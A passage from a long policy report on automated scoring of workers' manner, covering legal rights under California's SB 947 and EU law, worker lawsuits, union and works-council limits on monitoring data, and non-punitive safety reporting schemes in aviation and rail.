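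Other rules may fill part of the gap. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that, from January 2027, require larger businesses to give notice before they use technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in employment decisions. SB 947 leaves those rules in place. New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor phone calls, emails or internet use. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge. Colorado legislators passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed its start the following year.

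### Getting the data

The agent in Dublin can ask her employer for a copy of her personal data, which it must normally provide within a month. The EU Court of Justice ruled in the Nowak case (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so a score for the agent's warmth is very likely her personal data too. The employer may have to remove details that identify callers before giving her the copy.

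At about 200 calls a month, she took roughly 1,600 calls in her eight months. A file listing each score by date would let her point to circumstances that don't show up in the average.

SB 947 gives the agent in Sacramento only "a meaningful, objective description" of the data that the system used, and only if the employer primarily relied on that system. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers request a copy of their most recent 12 months of data, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Under the final text, an employer might satisfy the duty with a sentence saying that the system processed 1,600 call transcripts and produced a warmth score for each. However, California's general privacy law lets employees of larger businesses request the personal information that the firm holds on them, so the agent may be able to obtain more under that law than under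 SB 947.

### Getting an explanation

An agent can't tell from a file of 1,600 scores why they were given. The leading European ruling on explanations came from a case in which an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

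For a call score, that could mean telling the adviser who got 81 per cent that the call would have passed if manner items had not counted triple. A company cannot refuse by citing trade secrets either, as the maker of TrustStat did when researchers asked about its police scores. Under the ruling, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

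This right to an explanation applies only to significant decisions made solely by automated means, so an employer whose manager signed the dismissal letter will say that it doesn't apply. The AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on a high-risk system a separate right to an explanation, even if a person made the final decision. The postponement covers the sections of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not this right, which is in a different chapter. However, a worker can hardly rely on the right before the classification applies, so the agent probably has to wait until December 2027.

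SB 947 does not require employers to explain how the system reached its output. The named contact can provide "more information about the decision", but the act does not specify how much.

### Review by a person with authority

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where an exception allows such decisions, such as when they are necessary for a contract, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. It is difficult to say how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

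In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human contribution was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge and qualifications its reviewers had. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the decisions were made.

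The Court of Justice ruled similarly that December in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. The ruling concerned loans, but a lawyer for the agent in Dublin could compare a manager who always follows the dashboard to a bank that always follows the credit score.

The Platform Work Directive avoids some of this argument by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must give written reasons, and must reply within two weeks when a worker asks for a review. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. It also prohibits platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's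 emotional or psychological state. That prohibition is not limited to biometric data, so it also covers text, where the Commission's guidelines leave a gap. But the directive protects couriers and drivers, not the agent in Dublin, and it depends on national laws that were not due until 2 December 2026.

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". These limits are a real change in a state where employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

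The reviewer may rely on the data that produced the score or on other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The act does not require anyone to hear the employee's side. Listening to all 1,600 calls would take 320 hours, so a reviewer will sample them at best. Forty randomly chosen calls would take a working day and could reveal a pattern of misread silences. The act does not stop a reviewer from choosing five of the lowest-scoring calls instead, which would tend to confirm the software's scores. It also does not require the reviewer to understand the tool, and many managers in the OECD survey did not understand theirs.

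The word "primarily" may matter even more, because the act doesn't define it. If the manager in Sacramento adds two sentences to the file giving his opinion of the agent's attitude, formed after months of looking at her scores, the employer can claim that it relied mainly on that opinion. It would then not have to notify her, describe the data or provide corroboration. The European rule on solely automated decisions has a similar weakness, but the Amsterdam judges at least examined what the humans had done.

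### Proof and remedy

Proving that software played a part in a decision can be the hardest step, as 26 Meta employees found in 2026. In a lawsuit filed on 13 July, they alleged that Meta had used activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted rankings to choose whom to dismiss as it laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that the employees argue in their complaint that someone on medical or family leave cannot accumulate the scores used in the rankings. The alleged scores measured output rather than manner, but a system that averages an agent's warmth over the calls taken before sick leave could cause similar problems.

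Meta denied the claims and said that people, not AI, made the decisions. Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs. He found "serious questions" about the merits, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, but held that money could later make up for most of the harm, such as lost health insurance and unvested shares. But he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected four workers on visas it sponsored, because they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

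The workers had no evidence to rebut Meta's account because, as Orrick put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* that their lawyers publicly appealed for current and former staff to come forward. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick was still unpersuaded that the workers were likely to win and said that an injunction was unlikely. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick thought their claims, including a request for an independent audit, were better suited to private arbitration, which their agreements with Meta require.

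SB 947 is meant to address the problem of proof by shifting the burden to the employer once someone has shown that it used an automated system to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Meta workers would still have had to show that the company used such a system, which they had been unable to do.

An employer could also argue that the burden doesn't shift for an ordinary dismissal, because the act shifts it for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act covers disciplinary and termination decisions. Earlier versions covered deactivation as well, and the legislature apparently removed the word elsewhere but left it here. A judge might well treat the wording as a drafting error, because the same sentence of the act goes on to mention termination, but the agent in Sacramento could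 spend months litigating the point.

The act's civil penalty is a modest $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 50 agents without the required notices would owe $25,000 if each missing notice counted as one violation. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act and seek temporary orders, damages and legal costs. An earlier version let workers sue for damages themselves. Similarly, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that a Senate committee struck workers' right to sue from AB 1883, although the signed text still mentions penalties that an employee may recover. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees pursue many labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, may offer workers another route.

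Public enforcement has an advantage over a private lawsuit because an arbitration agreement binds the worker who signed it but not the Labor Commissioner, who can bring a case openly. How often the Commissioner does so will depend on the office's budget and priorities.

The agent in Dublin has better remedies, though not mainly because of AI law. An Irish employee with a year's service can claim unfair dismissal, and the tribunal can order the employer to take her back or pay up to two years' wages. The employer has to justify the dismissal, so a doubtful warmth score weakens its case. Under the GDPR she can also claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful use of her data. A right to the data behind a score is much more useful where the law already requires a good reason for dismissal, because the employee can use the data to challenge that reason.

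### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute specifically governs how American employers score workers' manner, but laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Meta complaint, for example, relies on federal laws protecting disabled people, pregnant workers and people on family leave. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center therefore goes a little too far when she says, in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), that there are "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management.

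An agent whose accent the software misreads could also sue for disparate impact if she could show that the scores disproportionately harm people of her national origin and that the employer can't justify them. She would need error rates by group, which employers seldom measure and have little reason to publish. She would also get less help from the federal government than a few years ago. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI from its website in January 2025, and that April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits remain possible. Job applicants are suing the software company Workday, alleging that its tools screened them out because of race, age and disability, which Workday denies. They can sue in open court because, as Wiessner explains, they never signed arbitration agreements with the company.

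Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill similar to SB 947, also by Senator Jerry McNerney, in 2025. He signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, along with AB 1883 and laws on AI-related layoffs and on surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. When the legislature passed the bill, McNerney's office said in the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the nation if enacted.

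### Enforcement so far

Most completed cases in Europe were brought under data protection law. In one besides Budapest Bank, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho had used algorithms to rate its riders without adequately explaining the system, ensuring accurate ratings, or letting riders obtain human intervention and contest decisions. Riders with low ratings could lose access to work. This is perhaps the closest precedent for demeanour scores, because the authority treated the lack of a way to contest a rating as a breach in itself.

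Workers who win a case may wait months for an explanation. In October 2023, six months after the Amsterdam appeal ruling, the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers had help from a union and a campaign group, Worker Info Exchange. A call-centre agent acting alone would struggle to match that support.

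The AI Act's ban on emotion inference has been in force for nearly two years, but its main effect so far may be on what companies sell and where. MorphCast, for example, moved from Florence to California, where AB 1883 will soon restrict its software too. In the United States, California's new laws have not yet taken effect, and the wave of lawsuits over AI that many lawyers predicted has not arrived. The scarcity of cases doesn't show that employers use scores fairly, because workers who don't know that a score contributed to their dismissal can't complain about it. Arbitration is also confidential, so a worker who proves that a system is biased may be unable to warn colleagues.

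## Case studies of limits negotiated by unions and works councils

A union or works council may learn of scoring software before the employer starts using it, so it can object much earlier than a dismissed worker can. Some have used this to negotiate rules on who sees a worker's data and what managers may do with it. Many of the best-documented examples come from telecoms call centres, where employers recorded and graded calls long before AI could grade them.

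### Two telecoms firms and two legal powers

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares contact centres at two similar telecoms companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Worker representatives at both companies protected agents' privacy and discretion against remote monitoring, but relied on different legal powers.

At the Norwegian company, management introduced AI software that extended its surveillance of staff, and video monitoring that could record agents' screens. When the union and management could not agree, the union went to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, a Cornell University summary (Greco, 2023), reports that the ruling gave the union leverage to bring management back to negotiations.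 *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), reports that later agreements restricted video monitoring and speech analytics, which is software that searches calls for patterns in what people say and how they say it. It also reports that a taskforce that included the union limited how far one such tool could be used to identify individuals' performance.

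The German works council negotiated its rules in advance. Management had to consult the council before buying new technology and set out the digital changes planned for the next two years. Greco does not name the company, but Deutsche Telekom's agreements, which Doellgast and colleagues describe in detail, have the same features. The agreements ban, for example, speech analytics that monitors employees' emotions and any attempt to analyse or influence employees' mental state.

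Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors employees' conduct or performance. The courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so describing a scoring tool as a coaching aid doesn't exempt it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore delay a system but can't be sure of preventing its introduction. At Amazon Alexa in Germany, a dispute went to an arbitration board before the two sides reached an agreement in 2020 that bars the company from using algorithmic performance data to promote or dismiss workers.

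Norwegian representatives have no equivalent veto. The Working Environment Act allows monitoring only if the employer has good reason for it and it doesn't burden workers unduly, and the employer must discuss it with their representatives first. The Basic Agreement, a national deal between the main union confederation and the employers' federation, adds provisions on privacy and bias. An employer can still go ahead after the discussion. The union then has to persuade a regulator that the monitoring is unlawful, and agents usually work under it in the meantime.

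Norwegian data protection law, however, covers every worker. Virginia Doellgast, who led the comparison, told Greco that many more workers in Germany have weak works councils or no collective agreement. Judging by the earlier survey of German industrial firms, having a council also does not guarantee less monitoring.

Two companies can show how representatives win limits, but are too few to show that the limits reduce discipline or stress. O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) add some supporting evidence from telecoms call centres in Canada, the United States and Germany. Where workers had a strong collective voice, especially one backed by law, managers monitored remote staff less intensively, disciplined them less and coached them more. However, countries with strong works councils also tend to have stronger dismissal law, which could reduce discipline even without an agreement on monitoring.

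### Union influence and exhaustion

O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, looked for differences within the United States. In 2017 they surveyed 1,894 unionised call-centre workers at six telecoms employers, in 16 bargaining units (groups of workers that share a contract). The response rate was 5.4 per cent, from a population of 34,959.

The researchers measured union influence by asking workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how helpful their union was with fair monitoring, training, protection from discipline and predictable schedules. They measured emotional exhaustion with six questions, such as how often work left people feeling burned out. They also asked one question about whether the employer used monitoring information to develop workers' skills, and one about whether the performance metrics were reasonable.

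Workers who rated their union one standard deviation more helpful than average were about 0.21 standard deviations less exhausted, which would put a typical worker at about the 42nd percentile for exhaustion instead of the 50th. Workers' answers on skills and metrics accounted for a little under half of this association. Workers who found the metrics reasonable were also less exhausted, by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of agreement. This is the largest single link in the analysis, and it doesn't depend on the union.

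Few respondents thought monitoring helped develop their skills. Their average answer was 1.96 out of 5, although all of them had a union. The survey had no direct question about how often managers used monitoring to discipline people, but O'Brady and Doellgast cite a 2002 study by Holman and colleagues, who found less anxiety, depression and exhaustion in call centres that used monitoring to develop staff rather than discipline them.

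The design can't separate the union's influence from other differences between workplaces. The researchers adjusted for the employer, the length of calls and workers' age, gender, education and young children, but not for who managed each call centre. If one manager coaches staff and settles complaints quickly, while another at the same company rejects every grievance, agents under the first will probably be less exhausted and think their union more helpful, even if union officials work equally hard at both call centres. Exhausted workers may also give low ratings to everything, including their union.

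Two of the four questions about the union concerned fair monitoring and protection from discipline, so the measure of union influence partly overlaps with the outcomes it is meant to explain. Local officials sent out the survey, and members who answer a union's email may have stronger views of the union than those who ignore it. O'Brady and Doellgast acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including the lack of non-union call centres. A stronger test would measure workers' exhaustion at several sites before and after each adopted a new clause.

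The interviews give examples of what helpful unions did. At one site, stewards persuaded a director that supervisors should leave their cubicles and help agents on the floor. At another, the union gave mock awards for bad management and publicised the winners in its newsletters. Such tactics depend on energetic local officials, which may explain why workers under the same national union had different experiences.

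### The wording of American contracts

American unions can bargain over working conditions but cannot veto technology, so their influence depends largely on what they get into the contract. In their survey, O'Brady and Doellgast quote a 2012 letter of agreement at an employer they call B1. It states that "No employee shall be disciplined as a result of monitoring", with exceptions for gross abuse of a customer, fraud, breaches of the privacy of communications, and cases where "developmental efforts have not been helpful". They don't name the union, but it is probably the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the subject of an earlier report by the same researchers, *Making call center jobs better* (2020).

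Under the last exception, a manager who has coached an agent about a curt manner and hears no improvement may use the next monitored call for discipline. The clause therefore requires coaching before discipline, which is a useful protection but much weaker than a ban. An agent or the union could still argue that the coaching was not genuine.

Contracts at other employers set numerical limits. One allows managers to use only eight monitored calls a month for purposes that could lead to discipline, and requires feedback soon after each. Another caps observations at 30 a year. Unions wrote these limits for supervisors who had to listen to calls, and software that scores all 200 of an agent's monthly calls weakens them. In the earlier example of hostile calls, a blameless agent gets ten false flags a month, enough to fill a quota of eight. A cap protects agents from managers who use software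 to pick out calls only if the calls are a random sample or the manager has to name them in advance. Requiring prompt feedback helps a little, because it stops a manager from searching several months of calls for the worst ones.

According to Doellgast and colleagues, the CWA has also won clauses at large telecoms companies and airlines that restrict discipline based on time measures, such as average call length, and reserve the data mainly for training. These clauses do not automatically cover scores for a worker's warmth.

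The Teamsters, the union for drivers at the delivery company UPS, negotiated limits on cameras and location data in 2023. UPS may not install new driver-facing cameras or record what happens in the cab, and must disable the driver-facing cameras it had already installed. It may still use satellite tracking, vehicle sensors and forward-facing cameras, but not as the sole basis for discipline.

The first of these rules is much stronger, because it stops the company from collecting the footage. The second, like the Californian and European rules on automated decisions, leaves room for a manager to satisfy the rule by adding a little evidence of another kind. If the tracker shows that a van stood still for 40 minutes, the company can't discipline the driver on that alone, but it might try if a supervisor also notes that the driver seemed evasive about it. A Teamsters official told Doellgast and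 colleagues that the provisions had reduced micromanagement and discipline and encouraged coaching. This is plausible, but it comes from one of the parties that negotiated the provisions.

Few American workers have such clauses. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. About 38 per cent said their contract had at least one provision on automated monitoring or management, and close to half did not know enough to say. Clauses requiring notice were the most common, and those giving workers access to the data were the rarest. The survey asked about the right to dispute decisions but not about bars on discipline, so it can't show how common those bars are.

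Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from union officials. One told O'Brady and Doellgast that "we have files and files of grievances we have won". A steward at another employer was contesting a final warning given to an agent who, according to the company, had not made a "quality offer" to a customer. The steward demanded records showing that managers had ever coached the agent on that kind of call. The case was still open, and neither account shows how many grievances the unions lost or how arbitrators interpreted the clauses. A published set of arbitration awards on call monitoring would be much more informative.

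### Five ways to limit a score

The clauses work in different ways, and some agreements combine several of them.

| Mechanism | Example | What a manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No individual data | Deutsche Telekom: performance figures only for groups of five or more | Listen to calls within agreed limits |
| Worker-only access | Deutsche Telekom: agents see their own figures, and team leaders may not ask for them | Coach agents who choose to share |
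| Bar on discipline | Parcelforce, UK: no disciplinary use of data on how drivers drive | Correct and retrain drivers |
| Deletion | B1: agents may delete recordings of their calls and screens | Train staff with recordings the agents save |
| Joint review | IBM Germany: a council with employer and employee members assesses AI tools | Use the tools that pass |

Withholding individual data gives the best protection against function creep, because a manager building a case for dismissal has no personal scores to search. The union can also check compliance by inspecting what the system shows. But grouping has to be strict. If a dashboard reports an average of 78 for a team of six and 80 for the same team without one agent, a manager can work out that agent's score as 6 × 78 − 5 × 80 = 68. The Swedish mining company Boliden uses a different safeguard in its system for tracking workers' positions,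 which identifies them by anonymous numbers. A union representative can enter the password that reveals a name, but only in an emergency.

With only group averages, the employer can no longer use the scores to find individuals who need help. If four agents score 85 and a fifth scores 45, the group's average is 77, which looks like a slightly weak team. The supervisor can still find the fifth agent by listening to calls, but the software was meant to save that work.

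When only workers can see their own data, they can still learn from it. American football's 2020 collective agreement puts a similar limit on sleep studies: an outside company must run them, players may refuse to take part, and the club can see a player's results only with written approval. Professional players can refuse their employer more easily than call-centre agents can. If four agents in a team of five share their figures with the team leader, the fifth stands out for not sharing, even though nobody asked. A union would struggle to prove this pressure, because the team leader has not broken the access rule.

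When an agreement bars managers from using the data for discipline, they still hold the data, so whether they have breached the agreement depends on their reasons for acting. A manager can use low scores to choose whose calls to hear, then discipline an agent over what was said, without the score ever appearing in the file. Parcelforce's 2021 agreement, which covers a pilot, makes such evasion somewhat easier to detect by giving local union representatives the same training on the system as depot managers. It also gives drivers a right to the data.

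A promise not to use AI assessments for personnel evaluation can be informal. The Japanese supermarket chain AEON uses a tool called Mr Smile in its 240 stores to score employees' expressions and greetings on more than 450 elements. Union officials said the tool was not meant for personnel evaluation. They reported more smiling and no complaints, and said they would intervene if managers misused it, though they could do so only if they found out. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some employers that used AI call assessments purely for coaching, which let workers judge which suggestions made sense. Where assessments fed into performance evaluations, context was often lost.

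Deletion protects agents less than it did in 2012, when the B1 letter gave them control over recordings and a supervisor without the recording had little else to use. Software can now score a call within minutes and keep the score after the audio is gone. By deleting the audio, the agent would destroy the only evidence that the score was wrong. An updated clause would have to require deletion of the score and transcript as well, or let the agent keep the recording for as long as the employer keeps the score. Deletion also deprives employers of records that they may need to answer a customer's complaint, and a firm giving legal or financial advice may have a duty to keep them.

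Joint review can adapt to new products, unlike a list of banned tools. IBM Germany's 2020 agreement bans automated decisions that immediately affect employees unless a human oversees them. It allows training recommendations that only the employee and their direct supervisor can see, and requires further scrutiny of uses between these two extremes, such as career planning. The works council also hears employees' complaints and can correct the AI's recommendations. Works councillors at IBM and Deutsche Telekom said their agreements had improved health and safety and made staff more positive about the systems, though they were judging their own work.

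Doellgast and colleagues summarise German case studies in which works councils struggled to understand the systems they were reviewing. At a logistics company, the council stopped management from using new software to cut jobs or raise targets, but workers had little continuing say in how the software ran because management knew much more about it. German law now makes it easier for councils to hire an outside AI expert.

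Disclosure can take years where the union has no right to it. In 2019, IBM Japan introduced software that assessed employees' performance and work attitudes on 40 items and influenced their pay. When the company refused to disclose the factors, the union complained to a labour commission. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to explain how it uses the AI in pay reviews and to negotiate over any questions about the method.

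The clearest record of a union catching breaches comes from outside call centres. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas had already won the right to bargain over new technology when a hotel employer introduced an app that told housekeepers which room to clean next. The union requested the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program to search it. Within a couple of months, the union had found hundreds of cases, each with a date and time, in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Breaches of a workload limit are easy to count, but the union could prove these only because it had the data. Access to data is the provision Hertel-Fernandez found least often in American contracts.

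### Employers' objections

An employer could object that monitoring works because workers fear consequences, and that a bar on discipline removes that fear. The police trials of Truleo somewhat support this, since insults and threats seemed to fall more when a supervisor passed on the results. If that pattern holds elsewhere, keeping scores from managers would weaken monitoring's effect on basic civility more than its effect on skills such as explaining a decision.

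Negotiation also takes time. A company that must consult before every purchase may get a useful tool a year late, or its works council may ask for something unrelated in return for agreement. The German works councillors argue that a standing framework helps the employer because it lowers the risk that the council will oppose an expensive system. That seems likely for a large company that buys software often, but less so for a firm with 60 agents that is considering one product.

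The most serious objection is that a bar could protect people who harm customers. Suppose software flags an agent who has persuaded several confused elderly callers to buy contracts they don't need. The callers don't realise what has happened, so none of them complains. Under Deutsche Telekom's grouping rule, a manager could not trace the flags to the agent, who might continue until someone listened to the right call. An employer could reduce this risk by letting a small joint panel, including a union representative, identify the agent when the software detects a pattern of possible fraud, much as Boliden does in an emergency.

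B1's clause would not protect this agent, because it has an exception for fraud. Safety-reporting schemes commonly make a similar exception for deliberate misconduct. Such exceptions are difficult to keep narrow. Representatives at two other employers told O'Brady and Doellgast that their contracts set no clear standard, so an agent who failed to use a customer's first name could face the same discipline as one who swore at the customer. An exception for "gross customer abuse" is safer if the contract gives examples and a person listens to the whole call before anyone applies it. Without these safeguards, a low score for warmth could be used as evidence of abuse.

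## The record of aviation, rail and hospital reporting schemes

American aviation has separated learning from punishment for much longer than most call centres have tried to. Since 1975, pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a neutral agency, and airlines have since added joint committees and protected flight recordings. These are protected reporting schemes, which let an organisation learn from safety reports or recordings but, within set limits, not use them to punish. Railways and hospitals have adopted similar schemes. The history of these schemes includes disputes much like those over call monitoring.

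### Reporting a mistake to NASA

Suppose air traffic control clears a captain to descend to 10,000 feet, and the captain sets the wrong altitude and levels off at 9,600. The plane lands safely, and the captain has to decide whether to tell anyone.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has the space agency NASA collect reports for the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It expected more people to come forward if an outside body kept them anonymous. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the process. The person reporting fills in a form with identifying details on a separate strip. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names included, and removes anything that could identify people from all other reports. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the person who reported, keeping no copy.

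The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and a regulation bars it from using them to enforce aviation rules, except in cases of crime or accident. The FAA says nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality while NASA has managed it.

Air traffic controllers may have noticed the 400-foot error too, and the FAA can act on what they tell it. The captain then produces the strip as proof of having reported. The FAA may still find that the captain broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the captain's licence if all of these conditions hold:

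- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the captain in violation in the previous five years.
- The captain reported within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

These terms restrain the FAA but not the airline. An airline that hears about the error from controllers can discipline the captain even if NASA has a report.

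### Joint committees at airlines

The captain can also report to the airline, if it runs a safety action programme. The airline, the FAA and usually a union set one up by signing an agreement, for which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) supplies a template. A programme manager passes the report, with or without the captain's name, to a committee of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what should follow, such as retraining. All three must agree, but each need only find the result acceptable. If they can't agree on a case that may involve a violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept the report.

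The FAA takes no action over an accepted report as long as the captain completes any corrective training. The airline should leave that training out of the captain's personnel file, and it may not use any part of the report to start or support discipline.

A report loses all protection if it involves crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification, which the FAA calls "the Big Five". Both the FAA and the airline may then use its full contents. The committee also excludes reckless or deliberate violations, but in those cases the FAA receives only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to investigate independently. The airline still can't use the report. Repeated mistakes of the same kind can also lose protection, so that a pilot can't keep using reports to excuse them.

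The airline keeps the right to discipline a pilot using information it obtained independently of the report. For example, it could act on a phone call from controllers about the 400 feet. Any party can also leave the programme at any time and for any reason.

### Why pilots walked out

Pilots at Delta, American Airlines, US Airways and Comair left their reporting programmes in the 2000s after disputes over how airlines treated people who had filed reports. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), a federal audit, describes the disputes. At Delta, the union objected when the airline gave extra check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying, to pilots who had filed reports. Delta's managers said the union thought it wrong even to interview those pilots.

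American Airlines' reporting programme ran for 14 years and served as a model for other airlines before it ended in October 2008, during contract negotiations. The pilots' union had accused the company of using it to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, according to NBC DFW, and sought stronger job protection. The two sides could not agree on how far the airline could discipline a pilot for an event it had learned of from a source other than the programme. In *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008), William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, blamed distrust between labour and management.

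Delta's pilots rejoined their reporting programme in January 2009, after about two years away and at the FAA's urging. American restored its programme on 27 March 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) records that Voss credited the FAA with keeping both sides focused on the issue. US Airways had also re-established its agreement by the time of the audit in May, which mentions no return at Comair.

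The Delta dispute shows a risk for employers who describe their scores as coaching. The check rides were officially training, but the Air Line Pilots Association told the auditors that many pilots regarded any corrective action after a report, including simulator sessions, as punitive. A call-centre agent whose low score leads to an extra session with a supervisor may feel the same, even if nothing goes on the agent's file.

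The auditors also heard the opposite complaint, that the programmes were too lenient. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in El Paso while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots asked within 24 hours for the accident to come under their airline's programme. The committee accepted it, and the pilots received warning letters. An FAA inspector complained, believing that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety. The FAA's representative on the committee, who had once flown for the airline, passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

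The audit recommended excluding accidents from the programmes and defining "intentional disregard for safety". The FAA resisted excluding accidents, arguing that employees might be more candid in a protected report than with investigators. Its 2020 guidance still doesn't list accidents among the exclusions, but it does define reckless and intentional conduct. The auditors also wanted to count how many other accidents the programmes had accepted, but confidentiality rules prevented them from seeing the airlines' records. Those rules encourage pilots to report, but they also make it hard for outsiders to check how well the committees judge.

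### Recording every flight

Flight data monitoring uses recorders on the aircraft, so it doesn't depend on anyone admitting a mistake. The recorders can store 2,000 or more measurements, and the airline typically collects the data every few days or weeks. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes the analysis. Software searches for events outside set limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach. The airline hides anything that could identify the crew when it first processes the data. A team of pilots and airline staff then checks whether each event is real, since a plane that switches to a parallel runway, for example, may wrongly appear to have drifted off course.

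If the team needs to know why something happened, it asks a gatekeeper, normally a captain chosen by the pilots' union. For a limited time, the gatekeeper can link an event to the crew. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot.

The FAA may not use the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. It first proposed a weaker rule that would have barred punitive uses but allowed what it called remedial enforcement. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) records that airlines and pilots' associations said they would not continue without full protection in regulation. Congress had already asked for such a rule, and the FAA conceded. To get this protection, an airline must have its programme approved and send the FAA summary data.

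That regulation does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots, so their protection from discipline depends on an agreement between the airline and the union. International policy goes further. The Flight Safety Foundation (2004) reported that 188 countries had agreed to make non-punitive flight data analysis a standard for some commercial aircraft from 2005, and that "nonpunitive" ruled out discipline by airlines as well as sanctions by regulators.

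### Close calls and cameras on the railways

American railroads began a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, in 2007. Workers report unsafe events that did not end in disaster. A federal statistics agency first held the reports, under a 2002 law protecting data collected for statistical purposes, and NASA later took over. NASA removes the names and sends each report to a peer review team of workers, managers and government inspectors, which looks for causes and proposes changes. The scheme protects against discipline by the railroad and penalties from the regulator, but NASA notes that each railroad's own agreement sets the conditions.

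The rail scheme has more published evidence of results than the airline programmes. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, studied four pilot sites, at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and discipline hearings at two, and safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human factors fell by 41 per cent. At another, derailments fell by 30 per cent and injuries by 18 per cent in periods when workers used the scheme heavily.

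These results are encouraging but don't isolate the scheme's effect. Workers may report more when a manager takes safety seriously, and such a manager might reduce derailments without the scheme. Part of the fall in discipline hearings results from the scheme's own rules, which exempt qualifying reports from discipline. The Federal Railroad Administration, which runs the programme, paid for the evaluation, and one of its staff was among the researchers. Still, it is much harder to reduce derailments by learning a scoring rule than to raise a professionalism rating that way.

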